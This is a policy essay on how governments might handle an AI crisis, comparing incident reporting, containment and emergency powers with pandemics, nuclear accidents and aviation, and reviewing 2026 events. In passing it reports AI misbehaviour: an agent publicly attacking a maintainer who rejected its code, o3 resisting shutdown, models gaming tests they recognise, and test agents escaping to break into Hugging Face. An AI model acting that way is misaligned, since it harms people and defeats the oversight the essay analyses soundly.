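Recalling a model becomes more disruptive as more people depend on it. If hospitals and electricity companies use it, switching it off could cause a second emergency. Aviation regulators faced a similar choice in March 2019, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX had killed 346 people. They grounded the whole fleet, and airlines went without it for more than a year and a half. But the regulators knew where every aircraft was and who operated it.

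Nobody has such a list once a developer publishes a model's weights or someone steals them. The developer can stop distributing the model and warn people but cannot delete the copies, so the situation is closer to a pathogen that has already left the laboratory. Governments can still reduce the damage by protecting likely targets, much as vaccination protects people without eliminating the virus. Ortega's proposal includes containment but leaves out published models, which is a large omission.

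Even finding the source can be difficult. In another incident that Gomez and colleagues studied, a volunteer software maintainer rejected an AI agent's code, and the agent then researched him and attacked him publicly. Nobody identified who was running the agent or which model it used. Health officials would start by tracing a known carrier's contacts and crash investigators by examining the wreckage, but this incident had no known carrier or wreckage.

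### How fast companies must report

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI, on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California's SB 53 gives them 15 days. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes the 72-hour deadline as one of the most contentious points in the negotiations.

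| Rules | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who tells whom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International Health Regulations | Report of an urgent event | 48 hours to assess it, then 24 to notify | Government to WHO |
| 1986 notification convention | Accident that may send radiation abroad | "Forthwith" | Government to affected countries and the IAEA |
| American nuclear plants | Discovery of the event | 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity | Operator to the NRC |
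| American aircraft accidents | The accident | Immediately | Airline to the investigation board |
| RAISE Act | Developer determines that an incident occurred | 72 hours | Developer to a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| SB 53 | Developer discovers the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Developer to the Office of Emergency Services, or to an authority such as the police in urgent cases |
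| Ortega's proposal | Company discovers the incident | 24 hours at most | Company to a federal agency |

The health regulations give officials 48 hours to assess an outbreak and another 24 to report it. New York's RAISE Act also allows 72 hours in total, but they start only once the developer has decided that a critical safety incident occurred. If a developer's staff noticed something alarming on 1 March and decided on 8 March that it was such an incident, their report would have been due on 4 March under the health rules. It would be due on 11 March in New York and on 16 or 23 March in California, depending on which day counts as the discovery.

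If a harm doubled every three days, it would be twice as large by New York's 72-hour reporting deadline and 32 times as large by California's 15-day deadline. Software can spread much faster. In January 2003, a computer worm called Slammer infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within about ten minutes. Even a report filed within 24 hours would come too late to contain something like Slammer, and only automatic defences or the developer's own engineers could act in time. The report would still help others prepare for a second attack.

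A drawback of a short deadline is that a company may understand little about an incident after a day. Ortega acknowledges this, so the first report would only outline what happened and what the company had done about it. The health regulations and the nuclear rules address the problem by requiring further reports as more becomes known.

Who has to report may matter more than how many days they have to do it. SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, which a California State Assembly analysis describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to be covered developers in January 2026. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers also see most of the early warning signs and have the least incentive to report them. New York's new office must therefore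 also take reports from the public, a duty listed in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. WHO likewise does not rely only on formal notifications, and it began asking about Wuhan before it had received one.

Neither state law in the table requires anyone to warn another country. If a model in California damaged China's power grid, its developer could meet every deadline in both laws without anyone warning China. A state law cannot oblige countries to warn each other, as the 1986 convention does for nuclear accidents, and so far no international agreement does this for AI.

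### Pathogens do not plan

Viruses evolve, but they don't know they are being watched. A capable AI model might behave well during a test because it recognises the test, or resist an attempt to switch it off, as OpenAI's o3 did in the Palisade Research experiment. Officials who monitor AI may therefore not be able to trust a model's behaviour the way health officials can trust a patient's fever as a sign of illness.

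Supporters of the comparison can reply that notification and isolation do not depend on motive. A developer can cut off a model's internet access whether the model is scheming or merely broken. This reply works for the first hours of a crisis, but not for routine surveillance. For that, governments would have to borrow from computer security, where defenders assume that the intruder is trying to hide.

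A second difference is that a model can be useful to the state that has it. Most outbreaks bring only harm to the country where they begin, so its government usually wants to stop them, even if it would rather do so quietly. A government might hesitate to shut down a model that gave it a military advantage.

Pathogens can be useful to states too, and the record of states reporting accidents with them is discouraging. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory and killed at least 68 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. A reporting duty alone will probably not work for AI systems that a government wants to keep secret. Other countries would also need some form of verification, or at least good intelligence.

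### When the harm is deliberate

Someone who sees every AI incident as an accident may look for a faulty part when the cause is an attacker. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria because, they argue, responders can rarely establish it at the start, and the health regulations apply to an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. Under these criteria, they still classed one clear attack, the Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign that used Anthropic's software, as needing an immediate international response.

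Gomez and colleagues excluded another kind of failure. OpenAI's systems had allegedly flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, and the company had not told the authorities. The case did not meet their criteria because the AI had not helped to cause the attack, but a police officer would probably think someone should have reported the warning.

Aviation handles this uncertainty by having accident investigators begin without assuming a crime. If they suspect a deliberate act, they must tell the security authorities, and in the United States the FBI can then take over. An AI agency could do the same, since the first steps are similar for an accident and an attack: disconnect the model, save the records and warn likely victims. The later steps differ because engineers learn most by publishing what went wrong, but publishing the details of an attack may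 help the next attacker. Investigators also have to drop their promise not to assign blame once there is a culprit.

### Powers that outlast the emergency

Containment needs someone with the authority to order it. On 11 September 2001, American aviation officials closed the country's airspace about an hour after the first plane hit the World Trade Center, and Ortega wants the government to be able to coordinate the response to an AI emergency just as quickly. But a government with the power to switch off AI systems might keep using that power after the danger had passed, perhaps against companies or critics it disliked.

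There is good reason for this worry. In November 1979, President Carter declared a national emergency over the hostages in Iran. Iran released them in January 1981, but his successors kept renewing the emergency for more than forty years. Under a 1976 law, such emergencies lapse after a year unless the president renews them. This limit has proved weak because the president, who holds the emergency power, also decides whether to extend it.

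The WHO's emergency recommendations are less of a threat because they are nonbinding and expire after three months unless extended. But similar nonbinding recommendations for AI would not stop a dangerous model.

The grounding of the 737 MAX is a better precedent. It was binding but applied to only one type of aircraft, and American regulators lifted it in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the flight-control software and they had approved new pilot training. An order to shut down an AI model could likewise name the model and list the repairs and tests that would end the shutdown. Ford's advisers never settled on such a condition for the 1976 swine flu programme. The agency that issued the shutdown order should need approval from a court or the legislature to extend it.

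## Which analogy would frame an AI crisis

Suppose one morning hospitals in Britain, Germany and Japan lose access to patient records. AI agents, AI models that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, have got into the hospitals' systems and locked staff out. Surgeons postpone operations and ambulances divert to other towns. By noon engineers have worked out that the agents run on an American company's model. They can't yet tell whether the agents strayed from a harmless task or were sent by a criminal gang or a rival state.

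### Five readings of the same failure

What officials did first would depend on the source case they had in mind:

| Reading | Diagnosis | Stakes | First action | Lasting remedy | Likeliest error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arms race | A rival state is using AI as a weapon | Which country will dominate AI | Strike back, or get ready to | A bigger national AI programme and tighter chip controls | Punishing a state for a fault or a crime |
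| Arms control | Rivalry has made both powers' AI dangerous | Avoiding a conflict nobody wants | Call the rival government | Agreed limits that each side can verify | Bargaining with a government that doesn't control the agents |
| IAEA | A company ran a dangerous model without outside inspection | Whether countries can trust one another's AI | Ask international experts to examine the model | A permanent inspectorate | Inspecting known data centres while copies run elsewhere |
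| Pandemic | Something harmful may be spreading | How many more hospitals will fail | Warn every hospital and isolate affected systems | A duty to alert other countries within hours | Expecting an intelligent attacker to behave like a germ |
| Accident | A product has failed | Patients' safety wherever the model is in use | Suspend the model and save its records | Independent investigation and compulsory repairs | Looking for a faulty part while an attacker prepares the next strike |

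Some of these errors would do much more harm than others. If officials put the chance of a fault at 50 percent, a crime at 30 percent and a state attack at 20 percent, striking back would have at least an 80 percent chance of hitting a government that had done nothing. Warning other hospitals, isolating the affected systems and saving the records would help in all three cases. Suspending the model is a harder choice because other hospitals may depend on it, but officials can switch it back on.

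### Which reading would win

Two recent events look much more like the hospital failure than anything in nuclear history. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm encrypted files around the world for ransom and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. It looked like ordinary extortion, but the American and British governments later blamed North Korea. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals in several countries postponed operations. The two events would have looked similar on the wards. Officials who relied on visible likeness would therefore think of a past computer failure, but they could not tell from the likeness whether the new one was an attack or an accident.

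The suspected culprit would probably determine which analogy officials used. If they suspected China, Russia or North Korea, they would think of WannaCry and of a contest between states. If the American company said its own agents were responsible, they would think of CrowdStrike. Hermann expected surprised leaders to rely on their existing opinion of whoever had caused the trouble, so officials could guess at the culprit well before they had evidence.

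Leaders' own experience favours the pandemic analogy. Donald Trump and Emmanuel Macron were both in office when COVID-19 arrived. Andy Burnham, who became British prime minister in 2026, was health secretary during the 2009 swine flu pandemic and mayor of Greater Manchester during COVID-19. The factors Jervis identified suggest that few leaders should be more likely than Burnham to think of an epidemic.

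Interests also affect the choice of analogy. A company that expects lawsuits would rather be seen as the victim of a foreign attack than as the maker of a defective product. Governments also tend to favour remedies that burden their rivals more. The World Internet Conference report recommends a system centred on the United Nations and criticises export controls as zero-sum thinking. Dodge and Hochberg, who want the United States to win the race, see China's proposal for a world AI organisation as an attempt to write the rules.

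Finally, each ministry has its own tools. A defence ministry can retaliate, a health ministry can coordinate hospitals, and a product regulator can order a recall. Dodge and Hochberg describe an episode that shows how much this can matter. In June 2026, supposedly after Amazon researchers showed that people could trick Anthropic's newest models into harmful uses, the US Commerce Department told the company to treat those models as subject to export controls, and Anthropic withdrew them from public release. Export controls were the tool the Commerce Department had, but they are an odd way to deal with a weakness that any American user could exploit, because they decide which foreigners may have a product.

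Together these factors suggest four predictions:

1. People will first treat the event as a cyberattack.
2. If a company admits responsibility, most will start to treat it as an accident.
3. Nuclear comparisons will come later, in proposals for lasting institutions.
4. Each organisation will recommend a tool it already has.

COVID-19 would probably influence the emergency measures more than the diagnosis, because the failure would look so much like earlier computer failures. These predictions were made after the events of 2026, so a match is only weak support, but a mismatch would still count against them.

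### The July break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face reported the break-in to the local police before it knew whose agents were responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). It made the attack public on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part five days later. The discussion then turned to what OpenAI had done wrong.

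OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, which implies that no source case applies. By late August OpenAI was also calling it a "warning shot" to the world, as Muncaster (2026) reported in Infosecurity Magazine. This is a metaphor rather than a historical analogy. It suggests that something worse is coming but not how to respond, and it fits awkwardly because people fire warning shots on purpose.

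Other people made comparisons that suggested a remedy. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, told Booth that nuclear operators and big technology companies have very different ideas of what is safe. Nuclear plants often keep systems physically disconnected from the internet, whereas OpenAI's test environment had a connection for downloading software. Khlaaf was comparing industry safety standards and did not refer to any particular nuclear accident.

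The commentator Gary Marcus did name a particular case, the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear collision. In September The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead so that the models could come out on time. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) wrote that this reminded him of the Pinto, and he predicted high punitive damages if anyone sued OpenAI. The Pinto is a weaker precedent for such damages than it sounds, because in the best-known case the judge cut the jury's 1978 punitive award from $125 million to $3.5 million.

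Three Mile Island may be a better source case, because an employee's warning also went unheeded there. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while, which resembles the near miss at the Ohio plant before the accident. Someone who drew this comparison would want companies to share reports of near misses, though lawsuits can discourage them from doing so.

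The experts Booth interviewed mostly recommended remedies of this kind, including mandatory disclosure, stronger containment and live monitoring. OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the break-in, because the state laws in California and New York cover only incidents that risk much greater harm. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, said an earlier version would have required it.

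People also disagreed about what had gone wrong. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Stokel-Walker that the agent had "not gone rogue" and had simply cheated at a task someone gave it. In October, Higgins (2026) argued in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that observers had too readily accepted the industry's story of powerful agents, when the company had failed to restrict them properly. If the main problem was a model that ignored its limits, researchers need better ways to control models. If it was a badly secured test, ordinary security rules might have prevented the incident. Both could have contributed, and the employees' warnings suggest that poor security was at least part of the cause.

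### The Paris Call and the November appeals

On 9 November several governments and AI companies issued the Paris Call. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) begins by stating a shared interest in AI that is safe, useful and widely available. Its opening paragraphs, which also appear in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), say that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. They do not compare AI with any past danger. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed and promised shutdown mechanisms, but the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak.

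Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reports that participants in Macron's Paris talks supported independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers. These remedies would be familiar to health officials and aviation regulators.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, came closest to a historical argument. In September he sounded like an arms controller, warning of a "race to the bottom" and doubting voluntary pauses that nobody could verify (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, he asked countries to agree on a framework for managing AI risks within a year. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*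 (2026)), an approach long used in aviation. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) adds that he suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

The next day he told the Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned people's trust "because we acted to hold their makers to account", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In 2023 he had supported an AI body like the IAEA. This time he used nuclear energy as an example of a regulated industry, which suggests licensing and safety rules more than inspections to catch governments that cheat.

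Guterres's examples are better evidence for strict testing and open reporting than for making companies pay. Regulators make aircraft and drug companies prove that their products are safe, but aviation accident investigators deliberately avoid assigning blame. American law has limited the nuclear industry's liability for accidents since 1957, and the main international conventions generally make a plant's operator liable and exempt the company that built the reactor.

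Burnham spoke on 30 November, soon after a cyberattack on Britain's welfare department. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI tools, though investigators had not finished their work. Burnham called for four "guardrails": human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and AI that serves the public. He hoped the G20 would agree on them in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027.

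The statement names no historical precedent. Its main images, a "tipping point" and a "line in the sand", don't imply a remedy. Burnham did refer to Britain's own record when answering MPs' questions. In the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he credited an earlier prime minister, Rishi Sunak, with creating the AI Security Institute, and mentioned a call for Britain to repeat something it had done before. He also suggested that independent experts might work inside AI companies. The American nuclear regulator has done something similar since Three Mile Island, but Burnham didn't draw the comparison.

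Most of Burnham's immediate measures already existed or were on the way. He could use the AI Security Institute, and he had a cybersecurity bill that would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Barker (2026) reports in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that Burnham's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience". These were ordinary emergency planning measures that did not require an analogy.

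### The December dispute over cryptography

Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the American government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, asked companies to pause the work. It wanted to limit further research to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises a New York Times report. It is unclear whether all the companies stopped (VandeHei, 2026).

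Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the research. They were thinking of a race between states, and the agency proposed secrecy, the approach it knows best. VandeHei compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime", which describes how it works but is not a historical analogy.

One source case that would have been useful is the physicist Leo Szilard's attempt, before the Second World War, to persuade other scientists to keep research on nuclear fission secret. A study that Hatz reviewed found that Szilard had limited or ambiguous success at best. In 1939 the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie declined to join and published his results, which illustrates how voluntary secrecy can fail if a single capable group stays out.

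In the other case, which involves the NSA itself, an employee of the agency warned an engineering society in 1977 that publishing cryptography research might break arms export law. Academics published anyway. In 1981 a panel recommended that authors voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication, and some did. This precedent suggests that researchers may accept a limited and open review more readily than a request to stop. But the case for delay is stronger now, because the AI companies may have found ways to read protected messages, while the academics of the 1970s were publishing ways to protect them.

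### How the predictions fared

The July break-in fits the first two predictions. Hugging Face went to the police, and after OpenAI's disclosure most discussion was about a company's failure to contain its product. It was an easy test, though, because the cause became known within days. If OpenAI had not come forward, suspicion of a foreign state could have lasted much longer.

The third prediction was less accurate. The September statement by 21 countries called for a body that would verify compliance, much as the IAEA does, but in November Guterres mentioned nuclear energy alongside aviation and medicine. Officials showed more interest in testing and incident reports than in nuclear treaties.

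The evidence is strongest for the fourth prediction. The Commerce Department used export controls, the NSA asked for secrecy, and Burnham turned to an institute and a bill that already existed. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), most of the leading AI companies are in the United States, and the Trump administration had brought executives together in September to sign an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation.

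In these public statements, however, leaders cited surprisingly few specific past events. Burnham did not mention swine flu or COVID-19, although he had dealt with both. Leaders who made comparisons mostly chose whole industries, and the clearest analogy with a single case came from a commentator.

One possible reason is that most of these statements were appeals that officials had time to prepare, and Guterres and Burnham did not have to decide within days whether to use force. They may have spoken differently in private, as President Johnson did. They may also have needed an analogy less because remedies such as testing and incident reporting were already familiar. If so, historical analogies matter most when officials have no agreed list of remedies.

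The Hugging Face break-in has probably also changed which analogy officials will think of first in the next AI crisis. It is recent, involved AI and had a known cause. If AI agents disabled hospitals in 2027, many officials would think of Hugging Face before Chernobyl or Cuba, and would suspect that a company's test had gone wrong. That would make them slower to blame a rival state, which is mostly good, but it could mislead them if a state or a criminal gang were responsible.

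### Preparing an analogy in advance

People who work on AI policy sometimes hope to influence a future crisis by making the right comparison familiar now. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. In an AI crisis, leaders will reach for a historical analogy.
2. They will choose the most familiar one.
3. That analogy will narrow the options they consider.
4. Advocates can influence which analogy is familiar.
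5. So advocates should make a good one familiar before the crisis.

The claim that leaders will use an analogy has good historical support. Even President Carter's advisers used analogies in a hostage crisis that many of them thought was unique. The events of 2026 weaken the claim somewhat, because officials who had tools available could act without citing a precedent.

Policymakers are more likely to adopt a familiar analogy, but familiarity doesn't guarantee it. Everyone in Johnson's government knew about Dien Bien Phu, and McGeorge Bundy wrote nine pages dismissing the comparison. Eisenhower knew the 1930s as well as Eden did and still rejected them as a guide to Suez. An analogy is much more likely to be adopted if the policy it implies also suits the people in charge.

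There is better evidence that analogies narrow the options people consider. Students who had read the fortress story thought of about half as many other solutions to the tumour problem as students who had read no story. This is also the best reason to be wary of preparing a single analogy, because if it fits the crisis badly, the advocate has made the right response harder to think of.

The evidence is weakest on whether advocates can make an analogy familiar. A short history changed how students matched Bush and Saddam Hussein to figures of the 1940s, but they read it just before the matching task, and the researchers had already told them which war to use for the comparison. The phrase "IAEA for AI" is a more encouraging example, because heads of government were asking for something similar within about three years of Sam Altman's testimony. But they may have had their own reasons, and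 supporters of a Manhattan Project for AI have been campaigning too.

The plan works only if all four premises hold. If they were independent and each had a 70 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 24 percent. The plan could still be worth trying, because writing and talking about history takes little effort and the stakes could be enormous. A bigger problem is that the advocate has to know in advance which analogy will be good, and nobody could have known that on the morning of the hospital failure. Years of teaching ministers to think of Chernobyl would have helped if a fault had caused the failure, but done harm if a state had caused it and was preparing a second attack.

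It would be safer to teach several historical cases, along with the main ways each differs from AI, and to prepare first steps that would help whatever the cause of the crisis. For example, a hospital can practise disconnecting its systems without deciding whether AI is more like uranium or influenza.

### Ideas lying around

The economist Milton Friedman made a related claim in his 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*. He wrote that only a crisis produces real change, and that when one comes, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He thought people like him should develop alternatives and keep them available until they became politically possible.

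Friedman was talking about policies, which may need no analogy at all. His own proposal to let currencies float shows both the strength and the limits of his remark. He had made it in 1953, so the idea was available when the system of fixed exchange rates broke down in August 1971. But governments first tried the familiar arrangement, setting new fixed rates, and let the main currencies float only in March 1973, after those rates had failed.

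Crises seem to widen the range of ideas that governments will consider. Hatz cites research on the period from 1944 to 1951, when officials seriously discussed plans for international control of atomic energy that would normally have looked naive. Those plans failed. One study in the review concludes that rivals won't accept a proposal that locks in one country's lead, which is how the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. An American plan to control AI chips could meet the same objection.

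Even an idea that governments adopt may turn out badly. Dodge and Hochberg call Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace a discouraging precedent because some of the technology and trained staff it spread ended up in weapons programmes. India, for example, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States. This is a fair warning about sharing AI technology as a reward for good behaviour, though the inspectors who later made such diversions harder also date from that period.

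How quickly past remedies arrived gives some idea of what a prepared proposal can achieve:

| Crisis | Remedy | Delay | What existed beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Conventions on notification and assistance | 5 months | IAEA guidelines on both subjects |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Agreement on the hotline | 8 months | Proposals for a direct link |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Peer review of American nuclear plants | 9 months | Inspection methods from the nuclear navy |
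| SARS, 2003 | New International Health Regulations | 2 years | A revision under way since 1995 |
| COVID-19, declared an emergency in 2020 | Pandemic Agreement | More than 5 years to adopt, and not yet in force | WHO and its regulations |
| Discovery of Iraq's weapons programme, 1991 | Model additional protocol for IAEA inspections | 6 years | Inspectors and basic safeguards |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | First limits on long-range missile launchers | More than 9 years | Satellites that could count launchers |
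| Hiroshima, 1945 | Opening of the IAEA | 12 years | No comparable agency |

Friedman's remark fits the top of the table well. Every remedy that arrived within two years built on a draft, a proposal or a working model. The Pandemic Agreement also had an experienced organisation behind it, but negotiators still needed more than five years. It seems to have taken longer because it involved scarce vaccines, whereas the hotline and the Chernobyl conventions demanded little of governments.

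The table can't show how much of the speed came from preparation and how much from governments having little to give up. The two tend to occur together because people are more likely to draft a proposal that governments might accept. The table also omits remedies that were never adopted, such as the Baruch Plan, so it overstates how often crises produce remedies.

Judged by these precedents, Guterres's one-year target is realistic for a duty to report serious AI incidents to other countries, especially if someone drafts it now, but much too short for an international inspectorate with real powers. The fastest remedy in the table took five months, so patients in the three countries could benefit only from arrangements governments had made before the hospitals failed.
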